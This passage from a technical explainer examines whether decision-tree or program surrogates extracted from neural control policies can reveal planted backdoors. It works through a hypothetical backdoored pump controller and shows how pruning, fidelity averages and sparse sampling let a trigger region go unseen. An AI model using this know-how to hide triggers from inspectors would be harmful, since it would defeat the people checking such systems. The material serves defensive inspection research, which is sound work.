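    if some ReLU unit can be both on and off in this region:
        split where the unit switches; convert both parts
    else if more than one command can win in this region:
        split where two commands tie; convert both parts
    else:
        make a leaf with the winning command
```

The algorithm takes the units in order, starting with the first hidden layer. By the time it reaches a later layer, it has already determined whether each earlier unit is on or off, so each weighted sum there is a linear formula in the original readings. To decide whether a split is needed, it solves a linear program, an optimization problem that here determines whether any readings satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In the two-unit pump controller, a linear program would show that B can't switch on below 2 m, so the tree would have no branch for that case.

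This removes only branches that no readings can reach, so the tree still gives the same command as the network for every input, as Chang and colleagues prove. In their worked example, which has one ReLU unit and three commands, one leaf covers only the readings between 0 and 0.001. Random samples would rarely land there, but a linear program finds the region however thin it is. That leaf is harmless because it has the same command as its neighbor, but the algorithm would isolate an equally thin trigger region in the same way.

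*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) introduces RES, which also handles continuous commands. RES produces an oblique tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of the readings with zero. The tree has one level for each hidden unit. RES replaces the unit's output with 0 on one branch and with the unit's weighted sum on the other. After finishing a layer, it substitutes these formulas into the next layer, so each leaf ends up with a linear formula for the command.

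Orfanos and Lelis follow one path through a network with two inputs and three hidden units.

```
sum 1 = -2.7*x1 - 0.8*x2 - 0.4
sum 2 =  0.2*x1 + 2.0*x2 + 0.6
sum 3 =  1.0*x1 - 0.1*x2 + 1.2
output = -2.0*max(0, sum 1) - 2.4*max(0, sum 2)
         + 1.2*max(0, sum 3) + 1.4
```

At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, the sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is on. Substituting its sum into the output gives 1.2·x1 − 0.12·x2 + 2.84, which is the formula in the leaf. At this point, the formula and the network both give 3.5. A proof by induction over the layers extends the result to every input. RES also works for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

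An exact rewrite keeps any backdoor in the network, including one with an out-of-range trigger, as long as the conversion isn't restricted to the sensors' normal range. However, the backdoor is still hard to find among the leaves.

### How many leaves there are to search

Ten lines can divide a plane into at most 56 regions (1 + 10 + 45), so a network with two readings and one layer of ten units can produce at most 56 of its 1,024 activation patterns. For d readings and a layer of N units, the limit is C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d), where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. A second layer can divide each of those regions again, so the limits for the layers multiply. The figures below follow from the bound that Chang and colleagues use and do not count any splits between commands.

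| Readings | Hidden layers | Most regions possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | one layer of 10 | 56 |
| 2 | one layer of 32 | 529 |
| 2 | two layers of 32 | 279,841 |
| 4 | one layer of 32 | 41,449 |
| 4 | two layers of 128 | about 121 trillion |

For wide layers, the limit grows roughly as the width raised to the power of the number of sensor readings times the number of hidden layers, so adding readings or layers raises it much faster than adding units. Chang and colleagues converted all their test controllers in under 60 seconds each, including a mountain-car network with two layers of 32 units. Their trees grew faster for cart-pole than for mountain car, which they attribute to cart-pole having four readings and mountain car only two. Their tests don't show whether the method would work for a walking robot with dozens of readings.

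These are upper limits, and real networks usually have far fewer regions. Orfanos and Lelis ran networks with 32 units for 100 episodes on each of eight simulated control tasks. The networks used between about 190 and 5,000 of the roughly 4 billion possible patterns, depending on the task. A second version of RES takes advantage of this by removing every branch the network never reached while running. A third keeps only the k most frequently used paths.

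Unlike removing impossible branches, this pruning can remove a backdoor from the tree. If no run entered the trigger region, RES removes that region's leaf, and the tree is no longer an exact copy of the network. The loss won't show up in the reward. The pruned 32-unit trees performed well on every task except one, a simulated swimmer.

Even a complete tree of moderate size is hard to read, for the same reason a soft tree is. Orfanos and Lelis can simplify the tests by penalizing large weights during training, which pushes some weights to zero, but this works well only for networks with a single hidden layer. An inspector can't do this to a finished network, because retraining would change it. Orfanos and Lelis didn't test whether people could understand their trees.

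Readers may also simplify a tree too far. One of the RES programs for mountain car has a single test on position and speed. Orfanos and Lelis note that the speed term dominates, and reduce the program to "accelerate in the direction the car is moving". The average reward falls only from 92.8 to 92.2, but the short version is an approximation. In a backdoored controller, a term that looks negligible in ordinary states could matter in the trigger region.

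### The backdoored pump, rewritten exactly

A ReLU network can't reproduce the original pump controller's rule exactly, because the network's output is continuous and can't jump from 0.71 to 0 at the edge of the trigger square (7.0 to 7.2 m and 3.0 to 3.2 bar). It can come very close, though. This hand-built version has eight ReLU units.

```
L = max(0, level)
a = max(0, 7.0 - level)       b = max(0, level - 7.2)
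c = max(0, 3.0 - pressure)    d = max(0, pressure - 3.2)

M = max(0, L)
g = max(0, 1 - 100*(a + b + c + d))

speed = max(0, 0.1*M - g)
```

The sum a + b + c + d is 0 inside the trigger square and grows with distance from it. So g is 1 inside the square and drops to 0 within 0.01 of its edge. Inside the square, 0.1 times the level minus 1 is negative, so the pump stops.

Eight units allow 256 patterns, but only 25 of them correspond to regions with any area. In eight large regions around the square, the formula is the ordinary 0.1 times the level. In nine regions, made up of the square and a very thin border, the speed is 0. Between them are eight narrow strips where the speed changes steeply. The exact rewrite would contain rules like these:

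```
if 7.0 <= level <= 7.2 and 3.0 <= pressure <= 3.2:
    speed = 0
if 6.990 < level < 6.997 and 3.0 <= pressure <= 3.2:
    speed = 699 - 99.9 * level
```

An inspector could sort the leaves by the size of their coefficients, which would put the strips at the top of the list, since 99.9 is about a thousand times the normal 0.1. Any network with a continuous output must have steep edges like these if a small trigger region has a very different command from its surroundings. Steepness isn't proof of a backdoor, because some good controllers also switch abruptly. Steepness also doesn't help with controllers that choose commands from a list, because the command can jump where two scores tie.

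A trained network would probably be much less tidy. Training spreads a rule across many units, so the trigger region might consist of hundreds of small pieces with slightly different formulas, none of which would look like the four-line program an inspector hopes to find. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Orfanos and Lelis tried their methods on a backdoored network, so we don't know how such a region would look in practice.

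### Why smooth units rule out an exact rewrite

Many control policies use smooth hidden units, such as tanh or SiLU, instead of ReLUs. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the input increases. These curves bend everywhere, so the units have no point where they turn on and their formula changes.

A network built from tanh or SiLU has no linear pieces, unless the whole network is a single linear formula. Both functions are analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values everywhere else, and the same is true of the network. If it matched a linear formula throughout one region, however small, it would match that formula everywhere. Splitting the input space more finely therefore can't make a piecewise linear rewrite exact.

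A network can still be rewritten exactly if its only smooth function is on the output. Orfanos and Lelis trained some of their policies with a tanh on the output and applied the same tanh to each leaf's formula. If the hidden units are smooth, an inspector could replace each curve with short straight segments and convert the result, but the copy would be approximate, and the inspector would need to work out how large the error could be.

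### Trees with a formula in each leaf

When an exact rewrite is impossible or too large, an inspector can still approximate the network with a linear model tree, which is a decision tree with a linear formula in each leaf. Orfanos and Lelis compared VIPER's ordinary trees with a version that had linear leaves, which earned more reward on six of the eight tasks, about the same on one, and less on one.

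Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, studied a surrogate that copies the teacher's Q-values instead of its commands. The surrogate has one tree per command and gives the command whose tree predicts the highest value. Each tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm collects a batch of states with the teacher's Q-values and adjusts the leaf's formula to fit them. If the fit doesn't improve enough, it splits the leaf at the threshold that makes the Q-values within the two groups as uniform as possible, then collects another batch.

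A formula fitted to very few examples is unreliable, so Green and Sheppard don't consider splitting a leaf until it has at least 20 examples per weight. The pump's formula would have three weights, one for each of the two readings and a constant, so a leaf would need 60 examples. They trained their trees on 30,000 examples. If that many were spread evenly over the pump's full range, about 12 would come from the trigger region, so the tree could easily stop splitting while those 12 still shared a leaf with ordinary states. The leaf's formula would then blend the two behaviors, and a reader couldn't see either one clearly.

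The copies performed poorly as controllers. Green and Sheppard trained two cart-pole networks that both got the full score of 500, but one tolerated more noise in its Q-values than the other. Trees copied from the more tolerant network scored between 54 and 75. Trees copied from the less tolerant one scored between 15 and 19, below a random controller's 21. Yet after pruning, the copies of the less tolerant network had the smaller error in predicted Q-values, about 1.1 to 1.2 against 1.3 to 1.4. When two commands have nearly equal values, a small error can reverse the choice between them, so a tree can match the network's values closely and still behave differently.

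### Programs found by searching

Programs can be more flexible than decision trees, but a good program is harder to find because a small edit can completely change its behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 17 works that use decision trees as surrogates and only five that use programs.

Verma and colleagues proposed programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) in 2018. The user defines a small programming language, and an algorithm searches for a policy written in it. As Orfanos and Lelis describe it, the PIRL algorithm NDPS uses a trained network as a guide. It first finds a sketch, which is a program with blanks in place of the numbers, then fills in the numbers so that the program behaves as much like the network as possible. PROPEL, a later algorithm, trains the network and searches for the program at the same time, keeping the network close to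 the programs found so far. This makes the network easier to imitate, but PROPEL is less suitable for inspecting a finished network because it changes the network.

Orfanos and Lelis compared RES with NDPS and both versions of VIPER. The trees and programs were limited to a depth of six in every column except the last. Higher scores are better.

| Task | VIPER | VIPER, linear leaves | NDPS | RES, depth 6 | RES, 32 units, pruned |
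|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 771 | 4,600 | 3,672 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 | 1,646 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 | 3,569 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −225 | −147 | −137 | −142 |

NDPS and RES produce programs in the same language, with if-then-else statements, linear tests and linear formulas. On Half Cheetah, RES scored more than twice as high as NDPS, so the NDPS search missed better programs that the language could express. A search could miss a backdoor's rule in the same way. However, the comparison doesn't show how well the two methods copy a given network, because Orfanos and Lelis trained a small network for RES and translated it directly, without having to imitate a larger teacher. An inspector can't choose the size of a network that somebody else has trained.

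Some recent methods use no teacher. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies one of them, ProRL, to factory scheduling. ProRL makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant, and keeps the variant that produces the shortest schedules. The programs choose among five established scheduling rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. On the largest test problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.0% longer than the best known, compared with 7.1% for a neural network choosing among the same rules. But like the trees from Vos and Verwer's solver, a program found this way can't contain a network's backdoor. To make a surrogate, the search would have to score each program by its agreement with the network instead of by its schedules.

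### What the language leaves out

ProRL's language would also limit what a program could express even if it had a teacher. Its conditions use five summary figures, such as the share of machines that are free. If five of ten machines are free, that figure is 0.5, whichever five they are. A trigger that depended on one particular machine therefore could not be expressed exactly, even if the search had unlimited time and data. The depth limit of four is also restrictive, because enclosing a rectangle like the pump's trigger region takes four tests, which would leave no room below them for any ordinary decision.

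Narrow exceptions are easy to write in some other languages. The programs in Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), *BASIL*, are ordered lists of rules, and the first rule whose conditions all hold determines the command. A rule for the pump's trigger region could come first, followed by rules for its ordinary behavior. But BASIL chooses its thresholds from a fixed set, so if that set contained only whole numbers, it couldn't express a boundary at 7.2 m. It also penalizes complexity, so each extra condition has to improve the score by more than the penalty. BASIL evolves its rules without a teacher, but the same constraints would apply to a surrogate in this form.

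Many control engineers would choose a more restrictive language, such as a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Its command is a weighted sum of the current distance from a target, the total of recent distances and the latest change in distance. With fixed weights, the same formula applies in every state, so a program limited to such smooth laws can't make an exception for a small square of readings. Because a PID controller uses past readings, a version with if-then-else statements could express some triggers that unfold over several steps. The program would need loops or stored values to express a trigger that the network must retain for longer, and RES can't produce either.

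Suppose an inspector copies the backdoored pump controller into a language that allows only a single number multiplied by the level. The best fit over an even spread of states is:

```
speed = 0.09994 * level
```

The backdoor changed the number from 0.1 to 0.09994, which a reader would mistake for rounding. A richer language wouldn't necessarily help. Adding the exception would raise the program's agreement with the network from 99.96% to 100%, but take four more comparisons. If the search deducts more than 0.01 percentage points for each comparison, it will select the one-line program.

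An inspector who plans to read the copy therefore needs a language that can express the exception and a search that doesn't penalize the exception too heavily. A restrictive language helps when comparing the copy with the network. The program can't learn to stop the pump at 7.1 m and 3.1 bar, however many triggered states are in its training data, so it will still disagree with the network there. But if the network's ordinary behavior is too complicated for the language, the two will also have many harmless disagreements.

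## What have people found by reading extracted rules?

Researchers have found serious faults by reading surrogates. The best-documented are accidental faults in network traffic classifiers. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced Trustee in *AI/ML for Network Security*. This tool copies a trained classifier into a decision tree so that a specialist can look for rules that make no sense. They tried it on seven published models. One was Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning controller that picks the quality of streamed video, but the cases they describe in most detail all involve sorting traffic into types or spotting attacks.

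### How Trustee works

Trustee needs a dataset, usually the one the classifier learned from, and the classifier's answer for each sample in it. In plain words, the algorithm is:

```
repeat S times:
    repeat N times:
        draw a random share M of the data
        fit a tree to part of that share with CART
        test the tree on the rest
        add the samples it got wrong to the data again
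    keep the tree with the highest fidelity
    cut it down to its k largest branches
return the tree that agrees best with the other trees
```

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting Trustee with S = 10, N = 50, M = 30% and k = 10. Trustee feeds mistakes back into the data, much as DAgger does. But a classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so Trustee never produces new inputs, with or without a trigger.

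The outer loop guards against an unlucky draw producing a misleading tree. When Jacobs and colleagues switched it off and extracted 50 trees from the same model, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs. Someone who reads a single extracted tree could therefore be reading rules that a second run would not produce.

Trustee also produces a trust report, which shows the pruned tree with the feature, threshold and share of samples at each branch. If a handful of features can classify most of the data, the model may have learned a shortcut. The report also shows what happens when the user removes the most important feature and retrains the model. If accuracy hardly changes, the data probably contain many accidental cues that can substitute for each other. The report also plots the values of the important features so that a specialist can compare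 them with real traffic.

The report gives no verdict, and a specialist has to follow up each suspicion. Jacobs and colleagues point out that one confirmed fault shows that a model can't be trusted, but a model may be untrustworthy even if no fault is found. Someone inspecting a purchased control policy would also have to skip the retraining step unless the seller provided the training data or the simulator.

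### Faults in traffic classifiers

One of the models is a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from ordinary traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's copy has only three tests, each on a single byte, and the first is whether byte 49 is at most 17. The copy matched the network's classification on every sample in the test data.

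Jacobs and colleagues looked up what byte 49 was. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the ordinary recordings had, which shifted the position of every byte after it. In those VPN recordings, byte 49 was a protocol code, either 6 or 17. In the ordinary recordings, it was part of the sending computer's hardware address, and only two computers had a value of 17 or less there. So a classifier could score almost perfectly on this dataset without learning anything about VPNs.

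To check the explanation, they changed bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN recordings to imitate ordinary recordings. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN recording. They then altered larger blocks of bytes. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Bytes changed | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.955 |
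| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference. The network did depend on irrelevant bytes near the start of the file, as diagnosed, but the specific rule was wrong. When many bytes carry the same information, CART picks whichever one splits the data best, which may not be the one the network uses. An inspector who took byte 49 for a trigger would have been wrong, even though the copy had perfect fidelity.

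Heartbleed is an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, recognized the Heartbleed samples in a popular public dataset without a mistake. Trustee's full copy of the forest had 899 nodes. In the copy pruned to three branches, the first rule labeled a connection as Heartbleed if the server's largest packet was over about 12,000 bytes. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well.

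Jacobs and colleagues traced both rules to the original recordings, in which the attacker never closed the connection between requests, so every example had the same unusual size and timing. They then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing the connection each time, and the forest recognized none of them. The new packets were about as large as the old ones, so the pruned tree's first rule would presumably have caught these attacks. If so, the forest relied more on timing than the tree suggested. The researchers found the fault only because they followed up the rule by examining the recordings behind it.

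A third model, nPrintML, reads 4,480 features, nearly all of them single bits from packet headers. The top of its tree tests bits of a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In the dataset, the attacks came from a few particular machines outside the network, so the model could identify them from the counter. Jacobs and colleagues removed one prominent group of bits after another and retrained the model each time. With only one header field left, its F1 score fell only from 0.999 to 0.990. On real traffic from a university campus, the model detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

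### What pruning does to a rare rule

Trustee ranks branches by the number of samples they classify and keeps the top k. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the remaining branches often reflect overfitting and can "for all practical purposes, be ignored". Ignoring them is reasonable when the goal is to explain most of a model's decisions, but a backdoor affects very few decisions.

The pump's harmful rule covers only 4 states in 10,000, so it would rank last and disappear, as it would under the pruning methods described earlier. The inspector would have to ask for the whole tree to see it.

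Heartbleed ended up at the top of the pruned tree, even though it was the rarest attack in the data, because Jacobs and colleagues had first repeated samples of the rare classes until all classes were equally common. The test data had only 3 Heartbleed samples, compared with 680,000 from a common flooding attack. With 13 attacks and one class of harmless traffic, each class makes up about 7% of the balanced data, which is the share the pruned tree shows for Heartbleed. Without the balancing, that branch would have ranked near the bottom.

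They could balance the data because every sample had a label. Someone inspecting a control policy has no labels for triggered states. Balancing by command, as Dahlin and colleagues did, helps only if the harmful command is otherwise rare.

The inspector could also reverse the ranking and read the smallest branches first. This would put a harmful rule near the top of the list, along with many harmless fragments. A tree with 899 nodes has 450 branches, and many of the small ones are probably accidents of the fitting procedure.

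### What readers found in game-playing policies

The clearest example from a control policy comes from Pong. INTERPRETER, which turns trees into Python programs, produced a program with six conditional tests. One of them compares the opponent's vertical position with a threshold, although a player trying to return the ball should be watching the ball. The rule works because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated.

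Delfosse and colleagues had already found this fault in 2024. They built a version of the game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and many trained policies did badly in it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in that one test in the program. The edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did worse in the altered one. The earlier remedy was to hide the opponent and train a new network.

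This shows that people can find and repair a known fault in a readable program. It is weaker evidence that they would find an unknown one, because the researchers knew what to look for. The program also can't show which cue the network used, because the two cues have a correlation of 99.9%. CART could have picked the opponent's position even if the network relied on the ball, just as it picked byte 49. Running the network itself in the altered game would show which one it used. Editing the program doesn't repair the network, so the owner would have to deploy the program in its place.

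In Seaquest, another Atari game, the fault was a missing rule. The player steers a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards only destroying enemies, not rescues. The readings that mattered most in a 16-node program had little to do with saving divers, and when the researchers watched the network and the program play, both fought sharks instead. The researchers then added one line at the top of a 32-node program to send the submarine up when it has a diver. This raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

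A planted rule could be as short as that added line, and it would be hard to miss in a program this small. But the faults in Pong and Seaquest affect ordinary play, so they appeared often in the training examples, and a rare trigger would not.

Programs this short don't exist for every task. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. It also matched the network on two simulated robots, Half Cheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. For such robots, an inspector would have to choose between a short program that behaves differently from the network and a tree too large to read.

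### Can people follow the rules?

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes explainable policies from interpretable ones. VIPER's large trees are explainable because, for any state, a computer can list the tests that led to the command. They don't meet the stricter standard of being interpretable, which requires that a person could work out the command unaided. When a tree has hundreds of nodes, a person can read every rule but can't keep enough of them in mind to notice that one is out of place.

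INTERPRETER also reports a survey in which 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy, including INTERPRETER's own programs and a set of polynomial equations. They rated each from 0 to 10 on four questions, such as whether they could check that the policy chose the correct action for the correct reasons. INTERPRETER's programs got the highest ratings. However, the form told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and none of the questions had a right answer, so the ratings measure how readable the programs looked.

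In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) gave 30 participants, all with some training in reinforcement learning, a decision tree copied from a network that plays the Atari game MsPacman. In each of four trials, participants saw a game state and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and participants rated their trust in the tree at the end.

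The tree in this study takes as input 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the game image, and nobody knows what the numbers stand for. In one worked example, feature 12 is 8,494, below the threshold of 14,173, so the reader goes left. Feature 4 is 531, below 2,305, so the reader goes left again. Feature 2 is 5,753, below 6,695, and the tree outputs action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this rule, but no reader could tell whether it makes sense. The pump rule in the earlier example looked wrong because an engineer knows what a level of 7.1 m means. If its tests had named only "feature 12" and "feature 4", it would have looked like any other rule. Qian and Zhao list the missing meanings as a limitation and hope a vision-language model can supply them.

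The method is also unlikely to include a rare trigger in the tree. It groups states by how much each feature influenced the network's choice, with one group for each of the nine actions. It then finds one state on the border between each pair of groups, records the network's action there, and fits the tree to these 36 states. A trigger can affect the rules only if its region contains one of those states. Fidelity was also modest for some trees. One tree for RoadRunner, another Atari game, outperformed its network but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states.

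Neither study asked people to find a harmful rule. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which people read a surrogate of a deliberately backdoored control policy. Such a test could give people surrogates of clean and backdoored policies that score similarly in normal operation, and count how often they correctly pick the backdoored one.

### Language models as readers

A language model might be able to interpret extracted rules that people can't. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used DAgger to train decision trees to imitate agents. For any state, they took the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, wrote out its tests as text, and asked a language model to explain the agent's action.

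Their main test was a simulated search and rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' rules themselves, so they knew the true reason for every action. In "rescue" mode, the agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. In "search" mode, they explore every room first. In "fixed" mode, they ignore rubble and victims and walk a set route. For comparison, the researchers sometimes gave the language model a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions instead of the tree path, or only a description of the task and the current situation.

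An expert checked GPT-4's explanations by hand, using 20 states for each kind of case in the two main modes. The table gives the share that were correct. In the "ambiguous" states, an agent would have done the same thing in either search or rescue mode.

| Mode and what the explanation had to identify | With tree path | With recorded actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal: strategy | 70% | 75% | 25% |
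| Search, ambiguous state: strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, distant goal: exact destination | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Fixed route: strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree path, GPT-4 nearly always assumed that the agents were there to rescue people, as the task description would suggest. This is a risk for inspectors because a backdoored policy also departs from its expected job, and a language model that sees only its actions may invent a harmless reason for them. Adding the tree path largely corrected GPT-4's explanations of the agent's overall strategy, but the details were less reliable. In search mode, even with the path, the explanation named the wrong destination for a distant goal in 15 of 20 cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may make fewer mistakes.

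Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations by asking 29 people to predict the agent's next move. Participants did much better with the language model's explanations of the tree path than with no explanation, and about as well as with explanations written by a human expert. A plain text version of the path helped them far less than the language model's explanations, which suggests that even a single branch of a tree can be hard to use in its raw form.

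The participants also marked anything in the explanations that they thought was false or illogical, but their marks had no statistically significant relation to the actual errors. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's behavior because the explanations could have been true of a different agent. An inspector who relies on a language model's description would therefore need to check each claim against the tree, and then against the network.

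The method also explains one state at a time. An inspector who asks about a level of 5 m gets a path that shows little or nothing about what happens at 7.1 m. A language model could instead go through every branch of a large tree and list the ones that look odd, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Odd rules without an attacker

Some odd rules come from the copying and have no counterpart in the teacher's reasoning. INTERPRETER copied a human expert's schedule for fertilizing maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program gave the same amounts as the expert every time, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the readings it relies on make sense. Yet its tests look nothing like a schedule, and one checks whether the nitrogen reading minus the plant's biomass is below −930.64. A reader who didn't know the original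 schedule might well find that test suspicious, although the schedule was harmless.

Other odd rules accurately reflect what the model learned, but nobody planted them. One network ignored the traffic and read irrelevant header bytes because its dataset was badly prepared. That flaw would be about as useful as a planted backdoor to an attacker trying to get VPN traffic past a filter. Similarly, a Heartbleed attacker could avoid detection just by closing the connection, because of how someone had used the attack tool when recording the data.

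When TrojAI's evaluators tested methods for finding backdoors, they also encountered trigger-like weaknesses in networks that nobody had tampered with. The program's final report calls these "natural" trojans. A detector that flags such a network has found a real weakness, but the result is a false positive if the detector was meant to identify sabotage.

The distinction may not matter to the pump's operator at first. If a test on the network itself confirms that the controller stops the pump at 7.1 m and 3.1 bar, the controller needs fixing whatever the cause. To show that someone planted the rule, an investigator would need evidence from outside the tree, such as altered rewards in the training records or an unauthorized software update.

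## Does a high fidelity score mean that the trigger region was copied?

No, because fidelity is an average over the states chosen for testing, and a trigger region usually makes up too few of them to affect the score. A surrogate can leave out the backdoor and still score above 99.9%.

### How papers calculate fidelity

When commands come from a list, such as left and right, recent papers use this formula:

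fidelity = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[surrogate(s) = teacher(s)]

S is the set of tested states and |S| is their number. The bracket equals 1 if the two commands match in state s and 0 if they differ, so the formula gives the share of tested states in which they match. Qian and Zhao use this formula, as do Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) in *ReShap*. Both papers credit it to the developers of SILVER, a method Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) introduced in *From Explainability to Interpretability* and Qian and Zhao extended.

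Both papers also use S for the set of all possible states. Nobody can test every state when the readings are continuous, so in practice S has to be a sample. Qian and Zhao, for instance, averaged their scores over 100 episodes.

The scores they single out are far below 99%. In the table, PPO and DQN are common algorithms for training the network. The logistic regression surrogate computes a weighted sum of the readings for each command and picks the most probable one.

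| Network | Surrogate | Fidelity | Surrogate's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO (Qian and Zhao) | logistic regression | 82.9% | well below the network's |
| RoadRunner, DQN (Qian and Zhao) | decision tree | 54.7% | slightly above the network's |
| LunarLander, DQN (Qian and colleagues) | decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the network's |
| LunarLander, DQN (Qian and colleagues) | logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the network's |

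On LunarLander, the surrogate that agreed with the network less often earned about four times the reward of the other. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. Fidelity matters more to an inspector, but it is too coarse to show whether the surrogate includes a small trigger region. On 10,000 independent states, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while a rule for a region the size of the pump's would change the score by only 0.04 points.

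The score may also come from a different tree than the one people see. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels to fit the page, but calculate fidelity and reward from the full trees.

Averaging the difference between continuous commands is no more revealing. The one-line pump surrogate is wrong by about 0.71 in 0.04% of states, so its average error is 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks excellent.

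Training a surrogate for higher fidelity doesn't solve the problem. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a penalty for differences between the surrogate's action probabilities and the network's, with a coefficient that weights fidelity relative to reward. In theory, the surrogate approaches the network as the sample grows. But the penalty applies only to states in the data, so a higher coefficient can't produce a rule for a region with no samples.

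### What the average hides

Let p be the share of tested states that lie in the trigger region. The score then has two parts:

fidelity = (1 − p) × fidelity outside the region + p × trigger-region fidelity

When p is small, the second part has little effect on the score. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical surrogates of the backdoored pump controller. For the operating states, it assumes that the plant spends one step in 100,000 in the trigger region.

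| Surrogate | Fidelity, even spread of states | Fidelity, operating states | Trigger-region fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the trigger, perfect elsewhere | 99.96% | 99.999% | 0% |
| Copies the trigger, wrong in 5% of other states | 95.00% | 95.00% | 100% |

An inspector choosing by overall fidelity would pick the first surrogate, although only the second contains the rule that stops the pump. The first surrogate also scores higher on operating states than on evenly spread states, because the plant seldom enters the region where that surrogate is wrong.

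Dahlin and colleagues cite a 1995 definition of fidelity as the probability that the copy and the network agree on an input X. That probability depends on how X is drawn. For mountain car, they used an even grid with 100 values for each of the two readings, or 10,000 states. For cart-pole, which has four readings, they used 10 values for each, again 10,000 states.

The cart-pole grid covers pole angles up to 12 degrees either way but speeds only between −0.05 and 0.05, the range at the start of a run. In the standard task, one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2, so the grid leaves out many states that occur during ordinary balancing. It also includes steeply tilted poles that a good controller seldom encounters. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that such rarely visited states may explain why fidelity and reward didn't clearly correspond for some of their cart-pole trees.

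Charts of which readings matter most use a similar average. SILVER and ReShap rate each reading by its Shapley value, which measures how far that reading moves the command from its overall average. To calculate this value, they compare the expected command with and without the reading, filling in any unknown readings from states that the policy visits. Qian and colleagues then plot the average size of this value for each reading.

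For the backdoored pump, the average over an even spread of states is about 0.25 for the level and 0.0006 for the pressure. A chart of these averages would make the pressure look irrelevant, even though its value at 7.1 m and 3.1 bar is a large −0.35. In a clean controller the pressure's average would be exactly 0, but an inspector who estimated it from samples could easily mistake 0.0006 for noise.

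### How many samples it takes to reach the trigger

If n samples are independent and each has probability p of landing in the trigger region, then

chance that all of them miss = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, an inspector needs about 3/p samples.

If samples are spread evenly over the pump's full range, p is 0.0004. Of 10,000 samples, about 4 land in the region on average, and the chance that none do is 1.8%. About 7,500 samples give a 95% chance of at least one landing there.

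Samples from normal operation are much less likely to include the trigger. If the trigger appears in one step in 100,000, 10,000 independent samples have a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Successive steps of a running plant aren't independent, so the inspector may need many more steps. If each visit to the region lasts 50 steps and the plant still spends one step in 100,000 there on average, a new visit begins only about once in 5 million steps. The inspector then needs about 15 million steps for a 95% chance of seeing one. With one command per second, 300,000 steps take three and a half days and 15 million take almost six months. In a simulator, the inspector can reduce the number of steps needed by starting many short runs from different states.

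The pump's trigger confines each of two readings to 2% of its range. A trigger that confines k readings this way covers 0.02ᵏ of the input space, so each extra reading multiplies the number of samples needed by 50.

| Readings in the trigger | Share of the full range | Chance that 10,000 samples miss | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | almost 0 | 149 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 7,500 |
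| 3 | 0.0008% | 92% | 370,000 |
| 4 | 0.000016% | 99.8% | 19 million |
| 5 | 0.00000032% | 99.997% | 940 million |

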